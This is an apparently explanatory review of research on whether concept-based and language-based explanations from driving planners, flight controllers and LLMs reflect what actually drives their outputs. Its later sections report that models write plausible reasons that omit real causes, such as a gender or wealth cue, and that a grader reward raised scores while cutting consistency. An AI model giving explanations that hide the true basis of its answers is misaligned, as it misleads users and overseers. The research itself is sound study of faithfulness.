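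Empty explanations are less likely to do well in a test of what people can do with them than in a survey of satisfaction or trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* used chess puzzles to compare placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain information that a player can use. People who received the actionable explanations did significantly better on the tests. Prediction studies like those for CW-Net are therefore more informative than such surveys, but a display that only shows the car's next action could still do well in them. If "slowing down" lights up half a second before the brakes engage, people will predict the braking very accurately without learning anything about its cause.

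## Simulator experiments that measure how much each concept drives the action

Because prediction studies can't measure how much a concept contributes to an action, researchers have to change the concept's representation inside the network and see how much the output changes. Rountree and colleagues did this for an aircraft controller, a car-racing agent and a bird classifier. They compared earlier designs, including CW-Net, with their own wrapper, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net). Its training is meant to ensure that the concepts present in a situation are the ones that produce the output.

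### Splitting an effect into paths

The measurements adapt *mediation analysis*, a set of statistical methods for working out how a cause brings about its effect. *Causal mediation analysis* (Fernainy, Godard-Sebillotte and colleagues, 2025) introduces these methods with an invented study of diabetes patients. In the study, having a regular source of care reduces the risk of complications by 14.4%, perhaps because patients get appointments sooner. Quick access to appointments is then a *mediator*, a step on the path from cause to outcome. Quicker access accounts for 8.1 points of the reduction (the *indirect effect*), and the other 6.3 points arise in other ways, such as better coordination (the *direct effect*).

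Let $M(a)$ be the value the mediator takes under treatment $a$, and $Y(a,m)$ the outcome under treatment $a$ with the mediator set to $m$. When the treatment changes from $a$ to $a^*$, the indirect effect is

$$E\big[Y(a^*, M(a^*)) - Y(a^*, M(a))\big].$$

Everyone gets the new treatment, and only the mediator goes back to its old value.

In a concept wrapper, the mediators are the concept *slots*, the sets of numbers that represent each concept. The treatment is a change in the situation, say from climbing to diving, and the outcome is the action. There is no direct effect, because the input can affect the action only through the slots.

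Having several mediators complicates matters, since they may influence one another or share hidden causes. Vansteelandt and Daniel proposed a solution in 2017, which *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) builds on. It divides the total effect $\mathrm{TE}$ into a direct effect, one indirect effect for each mediator, and a remainder $\mathrm{IE}_\mu$ for the way the mediators depend on each other:

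$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE} + \sum_j \mathrm{IE}_j + \mathrm{IE}_\mu.$$

The experimenter doesn't need to know which mediators affect which others. The drawback is that each mediator gets a random draw from the values it takes in similar cases, instead of the exact value it would have had in this one.

*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) shows that this substitution can create effects that no individual experiences. Suppose a drug makes half of all patients take their pills regularly, but doing so doesn't help them. Taking pills regularly would cure the other half, but the drug doesn't change their habits. The drug therefore cures no one by making them take pills regularly. If an analyst who can't tell the two groups apart assigns each patient a habit drawn at random from the treated population, half of the curable patients get regular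 habits, and the drug seems to cure a quarter of all patients by changing their habits.

Wrappers have a big advantage over patients as experimental subjects because researchers can set the slots to any values they like and rerun the output layer, so a hidden common cause can't distort the measured effect of the slots on the action. But an experiment can combine a slot value from one flight with values from a rather different flight, so the measurements depend on finding cases that are really similar.

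### From matched inputs to effect shares

The aircraft controller has four concepts in two mutually exclusive pairs. The nose points either ahead of the lead aircraft ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit"), and the aircraft is in either a climb or a dive. Exactly two concepts are therefore present at any time. Rountree and colleagues estimate effects as follows:

1. Take two sets of test inputs whose labels differ by one replacement, such as lead-and-climb and lead-and-dive.
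2. For a given test input, draw a similar input from each set. Closer matches are more likely to be drawn, and if nothing is close, the nearest input has to do.
3. Treat the "climb" and "dive" slots as one group, because their labels change together. Every other slot is its own group.
4. Build hybrids that take some groups from the climbing match and the rest from the diving match, and run the output layer on each.
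5. Measure how the output changes when a group switches from one match to the other. Average this over many inputs and draws, and over every order in which the groups could switch.

Averaging over orders gives what game theorists call the *Shapley value*. It matters when slots interact. Here is a made-up case for the pitch command, leaving the "lag" slot aside:

| "Climb" and "dive" slots from | "Lead" slot from | Pitch command |
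|---|---|---|
| Climbing match | Climbing match | 0.50 |
| Diving match | Climbing match | −0.20 |
| Climbing match | Diving match | 0.40 |
| Diving match | Diving match | −0.40 |

Switching the climb-dive pair changes the command by −0.70 if done before switching the "lead" slot and by −0.80 if done after, so its average effect is −0.75. Switching the "lead" slot changes the command by −0.10 if done first and by −0.20 if done second, for an average of −0.15. The two averages add up to the full change of −0.90.

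Each slot's share is the size of its effect divided by the sum for all slots:

$$\rho_j = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{IE}_j\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \mathrm{IE}_k\rVert}.$$

For the aircraft, a slot's effect comes only from comparisons in which that slot's label stays the same. The effects of "lead" and "lag" come from comparing climbing with diving, and the effects of "climb" and "dive" come from comparing lead with lag pursuit. Suppose the effect sizes are 0.15 for "lead", 0.03 for "lag", 0.10 for "climb" and 0.02 for "dive". In a lead-and-climb situation, the two concepts present then account for $0.25/0.30 = 83\%$ of the total effect, and the two absent ones account for 17%.

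These shares describe how much a slot moves the output when some *other* concept changes, so they exclude the largest effect in the example, the 0.75 for the climb-dive pair. "Lead" is present in both matches, so if its slot recorded only that fact, switching it wouldn't change the output. Its 0.15 must come from finer differences within the slot. These could be legitimate detail about how the aircraft is pursuing or information about climbing that has leaked into the wrong slot, and the share counts both in the wrapper's favor.

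The metric also averages the signed effects before taking their size, so opposite effects cancel. If an absent concept raises the pitch by 0.5 in half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, its average effect is zero and it would look harmless.

### Four training requirements

In CCW-Net, training pushes the length of each concept's vector toward 1 when the concept is present and toward 0 when it is absent. The output layer forms a weighted average of the slots, so a slot of length zero adds nothing to the sum. (It still takes up some of the weight. If two slots have equal weight and one is zero, the other counts for half of what it would count for alone.)

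Rountree and colleagues also add four penalties to the training objective. Let $h(M)$ be the output for the actual slots $M$, $h(\mathbf 0)$ the output with every slot at zero, and $\Delta_j$ the change from $h(\mathbf 0)$ when only slot $j$ is switched on.

- *Necessity*: absent concepts should have no effect. For each absent concept, a separate generative network supplies a vector that the slot might have contained if the concept had been present. The penalty is the squared change in output when this vector replaces the real one.
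- *Sufficiency*: the present concepts should produce the expert's action $Y$ by themselves. The penalty is $\lVert h(\mathbf 0) + \sum_{\text{present}} \Delta_j - Y\rVert^2$.
- *Independence*: the separate contributions should add up to the whole. The penalty is $\lVert h(M) - h(\mathbf 0) - \sum_j \Delta_j\rVert^2$.
- *Presence*: no present concept should be idle. Each has to contribute at least an equal share of the total change, and the penalty is the square of any shortfall.

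Suppose that $h(\mathbf 0)$ is 0, "lead" alone gives 0.2, "climb" alone gives 0.3, one absent slot gives 0.05 and the other gives 0. The full output is 0.6 and the expert's action is 0.5. The two present concepts satisfy sufficiency, since $0.2+0.3=0.5$. All four contributions add up to 0.55 instead of 0.6, so the independence penalty is $0.05^2$. With two concepts present, each should contribute at least 0.3, so "lead" gets a presence penalty of $0.1^2$.

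Independence and presence would be awkward requirements for a car. A stopped vehicle is a reason to brake if the next lane is occupied and a reason to steer if it's free, and no sum of separate contributions can express that. The presence penalty is worse. If a concept like "passenger pickup" is active but irrelevant, training would change the wrapper until that concept *did* affect the driving. The explanation would then be faithful to the wrapper, but only because training had made an irrelevant concept matter. (Rountree and colleagues describe this term as optional, and on the aircraft the other three did just as well without it.)

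CCW-Net's training changes which concepts produce the action, so a concept's high share can't be evidence that the original network relied on it. This makes the method difficult to use for explaining any existing planner.

### How much the present concepts carried

All figures below are averages over ten training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the shares. Task error is the average squared difference from the expert's action. The aircraft has two accuracy figures, one for lead or lag pursuit and one for climb or dive.

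| Task and network | Effect through present concepts | Concept accuracy | Task error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: CCW-Net | 94.5% ± 2.2 | 95.7% / 99.3% | 0.125 |
| Aircraft: CW-Net | 50.0% ± 6.2 | 91.2% / 98.2% | 0.122 |
| Car racing: CCW-Net | 89.8% ± 2.5 | 92.6% | 0.0419 |
| Car racing: CW-Net | 33.1% ± 1.6 | 90.0% | 0.0015 |
| Birds: CCW-Net | 91.3% ± 0.3 | 99.6% | not given |
| Birds: concept bottleneck | 41.6% ± 0.6 | 97.7% | not given |

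CW-Net recognized the aircraft concepts nearly as well as CCW-Net did, but the two concepts that were present accounted for only half of the measured effect, as would be expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four. Someone who read "climb" and "lead pursuit" off the display would have understood the situation correctly but missed half of that effect. MIT News wrote that CW-Net's concepts "faithfully describe" the car's decisions. On this evidence, that is too generous a description of the design, although nobody has published the same measurement for the car.

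CCW-Net's total was steady from run to run, but the split between the two present concepts varied. In lead-and-climb situations, "lead" accounted for 62.8% on average, with an interval of ±16.1 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points across the ten runs. Two wrappers trained identically on the same controller could easily rank pursuit and climbing in opposite orders.

Most of the improvement came from the architecture. CCW-Net without the four penalties already reached 88.1% on the aircraft and 87.5% in the racing game. Adding the penalties to the original CW-Net architecture raised the aircraft share only from 50.0% to 51.7% and nearly doubled the task error. The architecture matters because swapping absent slots changes nothing if training forces them to zero in both matches. CW-Net uses a single number per concept, and an absent concept might be 0.05 in one match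 and 0.2 in the other, so swapping it can still change the action.

### The price in the racing game

The racing agent sees the track from above and controls steering, throttle and brake. Its three concepts are "left", "right" and "straight", which people labeled on about 15,000 examples. Only one concept is present at a time, so it is in the swapped pair in every comparison, and the rule used for the aircraft would leave it without a score. Rountree and colleagues instead give it the pair's whole effect. This can overstate its influence, because some of the effect may come from the other slot. They describe CW-Net's 33.1% as the level expected from an even spread over three concepts. Under their scoring rule, however, three equally influential slots could give the present concept as much as 50%, so CW-Net's result is even worse than it seems.

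CCW-Net's task error was 28 times as high as CW-Net's. Rountree and colleagues watched both agents and report that both could complete the task. This is reassuring about their performance in the game, but completing the task would be a weak standard for a car.

The 89.8% for the game comes from a version of CCW-Net with one number per concept. Using 16 numbers per concept cut the task error from 0.0419 to 0.0031, close to CW-Net's, but lowered the present concept's share to 71.9%. On the aircraft, in a larger version of the wrapper, using 16 numbers instead of one cut the task error from 0.412 to 0.123 and raised the share from 69.9% to 97.3%. The main results use whichever size gave the higher share, 16 numbers for the aircraft and one for the game.

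These errors also suggest how little the vocabularies cover. CCW-Net controls the aircraft badly when it has one number per concept and training pushes that number toward "present" or "absent". CW-Net also has one number per concept, but without that pressure its error was only 0.122, so its four numbers presumably contained much more information than the four labels.

### The bird comparison

The 112 attributes in the bird photographs have no mutually exclusive alternatives, so Rountree and colleagues instead set each attribute to "absent" in turn and recorded how much the output changed. CCW-Net did not use the four penalties here, so the comparison with Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck compares only their architectures.

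CCW-Net was almost certain to score better on this test because its absent slots are already close to zero, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. A bottleneck unit that drops from 0.02 to 0 can still change the output a little, and these small changes add up because the average picture has about 105 absent attributes and only about 7 present ones. The 41.6% of the bottleneck's total change that comes from present attributes works out at about 6% for each of them, compared with 0.6% for each absent one. If every attribute had the same effect, the present ones would account for only 6% in total. The result therefore doesn't show that the bottleneck mostly ignores what it sees.

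The concept accuracies also need careful interpretation. With 7 of 112 attributes present, a network that always predicted "absent" would be right 94% of the time. The underlying image network had already trained on about 80% of the test pictures.

### Disentanglement scores

Before anyone measured effects like these, researchers commonly judged such representations by whether they were *disentangled*, with each slot corresponding to a single factor. The usual score, DCI disentanglement, comes from training a probe to predict every factor from the slots. A score of 1 means that each slot is important for predicting at most one factor (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026, *Who Guards the Guardians?*).

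CW-Net and CCW-Net had nearly identical scores on the aircraft, 0.998 and 0.999, but CW-Net's share of the effect in the right place was about half of CCW-Net's. The score couldn't have reflected this difference because it depends only on the slots and the labels. It would stay the same even if the output layer were replaced with one that responds to entirely different slots.

Rountree and colleagues give more prominence to another comparison, but it is weaker evidence. iVAE, which learns disentangled representations, had a perfect disentanglement score on the aircraft, yet its present concepts accounted for only 47.6% of the effect. Its concept accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance, so its slots apparently didn't correspond to the named concepts. In the racing game, the disentanglement score did agree with the effect shares (0.863 for CCW-Net and 0.078 for CW-Net), so it has some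 value, but it isn't a reliable way to determine what caused an action.

Disentanglement scores can be unreliable even as measures of disentanglement. Joshi and colleagues built a representation that had lost nine of ten factors but still got a perfect score because the remaining factor was neatly separated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which two factors were correlated. Overall disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, and DCI revealed the mixing of the two factors only when the researchers scored that pair alone. For a driving planner, the pair could be cones and stopped vehicles, and averaging over forty other concepts would hide their mixing.

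### Removing and merging concepts

The experiments most relevant to missing causes are the ones in which Rountree and colleagues changed the vocabulary and trained the wrapper again. These are the results for the larger aircraft wrapper:

| Vocabulary | Effect through present concepts | Task error |
|---|---|---|
| All four concepts | 97.3% | 0.123 |
| "Dive" removed | 94.6% | 0.124 |
| "Climb" removed | 93.9% | 0.124 |
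| "Lead" removed | 85.9% | 0.123 |
| "Lag" removed | 79.9% | 0.123 |
| "Climb" and "dive" merged | 97.4% | 0.122 |
| "Lead" and "lag" merged | 95.6% | 0.121 |
| Placebo added | 61.1% | 0.123 |

Rountree and colleagues conclude that CCW-Net "degrades gracefully" when the vocabulary is imperfect. That is a fair description of the scores, but the right-hand column is worrying for anyone relying on the explanation. The aircraft was in lag pursuit in 58.6% of the test inputs, yet the wrapper reproduced the expert's actions exactly as well without "lag" in its vocabulary as with it. Any information it needed about lag pursuit must therefore have reached the output through the remaining slots.

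Some of that is harmless, because an aircraft that isn't in lead pursuit must be in lag pursuit. But a single yes-or-no fact can't replace the detail that 16 numbers used to hold. The rest of that detail presumably moved into "climb" and "dive", which would then have received credit for it. In *Measuring What Matters*, a design with a vector for each concept also encoded a concept missing from its list, the shape of a robot's feet, but made little use of it.

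The aircraft is always in either a climb or a dive, so the concept that merges the two is always present, and naming it gives a pilot no information. The wrapper still flew as well as before, and 97.4% of the effect went through present concepts, so the numbers behind the label must have contained all the information that separates a climb from a dive. A vocabulary can therefore have a nearly perfect effect share while explaining almost nothing.

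The racing results are less consistent. Removing "straight" lowered the share from 75.3% to 65.8% and more than tripled the task error. Removing "right" doubled the task error but raised the share to 82.1%, though the intervals overlap. In these tests the average covers only situations where a listed concept is present, so removing "right" excludes right turns from the score even though the display can't explain them.

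A different test asks what the labels alone can support. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, count a concept as relevant if removing it would make an agent confuse states that call for different actions. They define the error of a vocabulary as

$$\epsilon = \max_{s,s'\,:\,g(s)=g(s')}\ \max_a\, |Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|,$$

where $g(s)$ lists the concept values in state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the long-term reward expected after action $a$. In words, they look for the two states that most need telling apart among those the vocabulary treats as identical. They also prove that an agent using only the concepts loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in long-term reward, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. (With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, so the guarantee is seldom informative in practice.)

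A vocabulary that merged "climb" and "dive" would do badly on this test, because states that require opposite pitch commands would look the same. The test would usefully complement the effect shares. However, the algorithm chooses from a list of candidate concepts, so it can show that a vocabulary is inadequate but can't supply a concept that nobody proposed.

### A concept with no meaning

Adding a placebo, a concept that stands for nothing, is a simple and rather severe test. In the smaller aircraft wrapper, the placebo accounted for 98.2% of the effect without the four penalties and 28.2% with them.

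The first figure shows that an explanation can fail almost completely even when the other measurements look fine. The wrapper recognized the real concepts with the usual accuracy (95.7% and 99.4%), its disentanglement score was 0.999, and its task error was slightly lower than without the placebo. Yet almost all of the measured influence on the action went through the placebo slot, which had no meaning. Presumably that slot was the easiest place to put information that didn't fit in the named slots, much like the unnamed side channels that some designs add on purpose.

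The second figure is a big improvement but still poor. An even spread over five concepts would give each 20%, so the placebo still mattered more than the average concept. Its share was 36.2% in the larger wrapper and 34.6% in the racing game, where an even spread over four concepts would give each 25%. Real vocabularies don't include placebos, but they do include concepts that are irrelevant to a particular decision. "Clear skies" could be given weight in the same way when the car brakes for something not in the vocabulary.

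The placebo test is also easy to run. An engineer can add a meaningless slot to any wrapper, retrain the wrapper, and measure how much of the effect is attributed to that slot.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

When Rountree and colleagues made 10% of the concept labels wrong, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% on the aircraft and from 75.3% to 61.8% in the racing game. Concept accuracy fell only slightly (from 96.4% to 96.2% for lead and lag pursuit, and from 93.4% to 92.3% in the game), and the task error didn't increase. With 20% of the labels wrong, the shares were 66.1% on the aircraft and 44.9% in the game.

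A likely reason is that wrong labels prevent absent slots from being trained to zero. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the best prediction for an absent concept is 0.1, which is well below the threshold for "present". Accuracy therefore stays high, but every absent slot keeps some length that the model can learn to use.

Missing labels did much less damage. With labels on only 10% of the examples, the shares were 93.3% and 77.9%, within the noise of the results with full labeling. This suggests that a driving company would do better to pay people to label fewer scenes carefully than to have a program label millions roughly.

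### When an absent concept is the reason

All of these shares rest on the assumption that absent concepts should have no effect, which isn't true in general. A car may drive on *because* there is no cyclist, and a passenger who asks why it didn't slow down should be told that.

Image networks often rely on the absence of a pattern. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) took the 100 photographs that most strongly activated each channel in the last layer of a standard image classifier, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. A random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68. A patch showing whatever the channel responded to least lowered it to 0.94, so the channels had been active partly because that pattern was missing. Many of these patterns came from closely related classes; for example, the absence of a spaniel's snout helps identify an Irish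 setter.

A second experiment shows that a fault can lie in how a network uses the absence of a concept. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign case had a colored patch beside it. A standard correction then stopped the network from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The network still recognized only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present, because it had also learned to treat the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Correcting for both raised the figure to 43%.

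CCW-Net's effect shares would miss the influence of a cyclist's absence. On an open road, the "cyclist" slot is near zero in both matched inputs, so swapping it changes nothing and its share is zero. The car's decision to drive on might still depend entirely on the slot being near zero, but only switching the slot on would reveal this.

The necessity penalty does activate the cyclist slot, but it also penalizes the wrapper for responding. Suppose that a cyclist should add 0.8 to the braking command, and that cyclists appear in 1% of scenes. In each of the other scenes, training inserts a cyclist into the slot and penalizes any braking that results. If the output layer simply adds up contributions, and the task error counts ten times as much as the necessity penalty (the weights that Rountree and colleagues used), the combined loss is lowest when a cyclist adds only about 0.07. The wrapper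 would therefore almost ignore cyclists unless it could use the other slots to tell whether the cyclist was real, which encourages information about cyclists to leak into those slots.

The problem didn't arise in the experiments because they used the penalties only where concepts were mutually exclusive. An aircraft never climbs and dives at once, so the output layer can learn to ignore "dive" when "climb" is on without making the aircraft fly worse. Most driving concepts aren't mutually exclusive. A cyclist, a stopped vehicle and an intersection can appear together or separately, and each should change what the car does when it appears.

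### From simulators to a road planner

Rountree and colleagues point out that their estimator works on any network whose output depends only on its concept representations. In principle, someone could run it on recordings from the MIT and Motional test car to measure how much of CW-Net's braking goes through the concepts on the display. However, these control tasks involve only three or four concepts, and driving on a city street is much more complex.

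The estimator also needs at least 100 examples on each side of a comparison, and similar scenes that differ in one concept. These would be hard to find for a rare event like the phantom vehicle by the cone, and an average over many stops wouldn't show what caused that particular stop. For a single stop, replaying the recording with the "stopped vehicle" unit overwritten is simpler and tests the cause more directly.

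## Driving models that explain themselves in sentences

A planner that explains itself in ordinary language does not have to choose from a list of concepts. *Vision-language-action models* produce a trajectory from camera images and text, often with a written reason for it. The reason could be "slowing because the cyclist may slip on the wet road", even if nobody had listed "wet road" as a concept. In this sense free text removes the vocabulary limit, since a sentence can express almost anything people have words for.

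A driving model that explains itself in sentences learns which reasons to give from examples, so its explanations can reflect the habits and categories of whoever produced those examples. An explanation may also have little to do with how the model arrived at the trajectory.

### How the models learn to give reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a reason of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A separate decoder then produces a trajectory for the next six seconds. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason.

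NVIDIA built a training set of 700,000 video segments with reasons attached. Models such as GPT-5 did most of the labeling, and people did the rest by a similar procedure:

1. Choose a moment just before the car changes what it is doing.
2. List the things visible in the preceding two seconds that might explain the change.
3. Watch the next six seconds and choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list of 15.
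4. Write a short explanation linking the decision to its causes.

Step 2 comes before step 3 so that nobody explains a decision by something that hadn't happened yet. The list of possible causes is open-ended, but the labeling rules favor some causes over others. For example, annotators should name a stopped car ahead as the cause, rather than the red light that stopped it. This is sensible for describing traffic, but a model trained on these labels will tend to write "stopped car" even if its own trajectory depends on the light.

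Motional has a dataset of this kind too, and announced its release on September 8 (Motional, 2026). *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset's 20,000 clips of unusual driving situations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the reasons and human experts corrected them. The prompt included the path the car went on to take and instructed Gemini to treat it as the truth. If the images, traffic signals or map seemed to conflict with the path, Gemini had to interpret the scene in a way that justified the path.

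The prompt also required the single most restrictive constraint, giving priority to collision risks, then traffic rules, road shape and efficiency. If a driver slows for a sharp bend with a van stopped nearby, the label may name the van instead of the bend. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human checking can't eliminate hindsight or the biases of the labeling scheme. They also warn that a good score on their benchmark is not evidence that a model has recovered a causal decision process.

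Both datasets contain an observer's explanations of recorded driving, so none of the labels describes why the network being trained does anything. This matters most when the network makes a mistake. When a recorded driver brakes for a stopped vehicle, the vehicle is really there. A model trained on such examples would probably have attributed the stop in Motional's road test to the traffic cone, because the cone was there and the phantom vehicle wasn't.

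### Rewarding better reasons

After this training, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to improve the reasons. One reward came from another AI model, which graded each reason from 0 to 5 by how well it matched the label. With this reward alone, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the share of reasons that matched the trajectory fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

NVIDIA then added a reward for consistency. A program converts the trajectory into simple motions such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", works out the intended action from the text, and gives 1 point if the two agree on both speed and steering. This raised the consistency score to 0.85 and left the average grade at 4.5.

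The program gives no points if it can't match the text to a decision on its fixed list, so the reward again limits the vocabulary, at least for actions. The consistency reward also doesn't depend on the stated cause, so "slowing for the cyclist" and "slowing for the cone" earn the same point if the car slows. The grader compares the stated cause with the label, not with whatever produced the trajectory.

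### Agreement without influence

Suppose a model computes its reason $r$ from the input $x$, and its trajectory from both:

$$r = g(x), \qquad \tau = f(x, r).$$

If $f$ ignores $r$, the reason has no effect on the driving, but the two can still agree every time because both depend on $x$. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some driving models have this structure. Koh and colleagues' network with separate branches for concepts and answers has the same structure.

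In the planner that Huang and colleagues built for their dataset, for example, the trajectory network receives activations for the images and instructions but none for the written reason. Training the planner to explain driving decisions still raised its planning score from 64.98 to 70.91 out of 100, even though it wrote no reasons during the test. A version whose trajectory did depend on the written reason scored 70.23 and took 8.5 times as long. Learning to write reasons evidently improved the network's internal representation of the scene, but writing them during the test did not raise the score further.

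NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 had 12% lower trajectory error in difficult scenes than a version trained on trajectories alone. This improvement can't count as evidence that the written reason steers the car, given Huang and colleagues' result. The reason can influence the trajectory in Alpamayo, but the decoder has access to the language model's stored activations for the images as well as the text, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). The images therefore act like the side channels in some concept bottlenecks.

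The text may not depend much on the images either. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) degraded or removed the camera images and found that vision-language models often still gave fluent, plausible answers about driving. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) kept the images and asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Eight of the ten models built for driving did worse on questions about visible but irrelevant objects, such as a car parked on the shoulder, than on questions about objects that mattered. Chembu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to treat conspicuous objects as causes.

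They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's accuracy on these questions and its trajectory error. But thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and comparing models can't show whether the text influences the trajectory within any one of them.

### Editing the written reason

The direct test is to change the reason and leave everything else alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They let a model write its reason for a recorded scene, replaced the reason with an edited one, and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images, motion history and random seed. Any change of wording might disturb the trajectory a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

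$$\Delta = D(\tau_{\text{edited}}, \tau_{\text{original}}) - D(\tau_{\text{paraphrased}}, \tau_{\text{original}}),$$

where $D$ is the average distance between two trajectories. To give a sense of scale, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked out the cameras. These are the results in meters for three of the models, on 349 recorded driving events:

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
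|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Reason replaced with meaningless filler | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Decision rewritten, e.g. left becomes right | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Decision negated with a template | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA responded more when its text was deleted than when the meaning was changed, and so did the fourth model, ORION, on a different dataset. Alpamayo-1.5 barely responded to deletion but responded clearly to every change of meaning. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had not been trained with reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo-1.5 had, so this training may have strengthened the link between text and trajectory.

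Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak. The largest effect of changing the text's meaning came from rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision, and even that was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. This is a demanding comparison, since blanking the cameras removes the model's view of the road. In the same test, the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory moved by about 2.1 meters. A two-meter shift sideways is more than half the width of a typical lane, while the same shift along the road is a trivial change in speed, and the distance measure doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show whether the trajectory moved in the direction the new text called for.

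The results for AutoVLA and ORION may understate the influence of their text. These models write much longer explanations than Alpamayo does, and the edits that changed the meaning altered only the passage justifying the decision. The rest of the text could still have conveyed the original plan.

Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons and found that its trajectory didn't change at all. They tested only one scene, though, and an average change of 0.6 meters over 349 events could include many events with no change.

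### Doing what the text announces

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasons matched the driving. For every case in which a model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right, they recorded the side on which its trajectory ended. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

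So AutoVLA's text predicts its steering very well, yet changing the text's meaning hardly affects the trajectory. A shared input would produce this pattern, because the model could detect a left turn and then both write "left" and turn left, without the word causing the turn. A passenger who compared the text with the car's movements would still find the explanations very convincing.

Alpamayo's poor result may be partly due to how it was measured. Many of its announcements describe small nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. Comparing the trajectory with the lane's center line would be a fairer test.

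In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections. They then had the model write a new reason and plan a new trajectory. In all the cases they examined, the new reason no longer cited the missing object, so the text did depend on the images. The trajectory did not always change. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The truck was evidently not necessary for the original path, though it was a plausible reason for it. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often the reason changed while the trajectory did not.

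### Comparing stated causes with measured ones

Removing only the objects named in a reason can show that a stated cause is false, but it can't reveal a real cause that the reason omits. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a method to look for both kinds of error in language models' explanations. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

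The full method works as follows:

1. A helper model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and suggests other values for each.
2. The helper rewrites the question, changing or removing one concept at a time.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. For each concept, the researchers estimate how much changing it shifts the distribution of answers.
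5. The helper reads the explanations and records how often they imply that the concept mattered.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the results of steps 4 and 5 across all the concepts in the question.

The measure in step 4 is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

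Here $Y$ is the answer, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the concept's value changed from $c$ to $c'$, and $\mathcal{C}'$ is the set of alternative values. Fifty answers per version give a noisy estimate, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that assumes related concepts have effects of similar size.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. The low-income man is asking for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. These are the results for GPT-4o:

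| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question couldn't be settled, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the model cautious about questions that mention social groups, a cause its explanations left out. The ordinary correlation between the two columns is −0.50, but the published score is −0.34 because the statistical model pulls each question's score toward the dataset average.

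On 30 such questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, GPT-4o 0.56 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models, all of which are now old. One medical question, about a patient with an eating disorder, produced a misattribution like those in driving. The concept of her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of that effect.

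A correlation also doesn't measure how often explanations mention anything. A model could get a perfect score even if only 2% of its explanations cited its main cause and none cited anything else.

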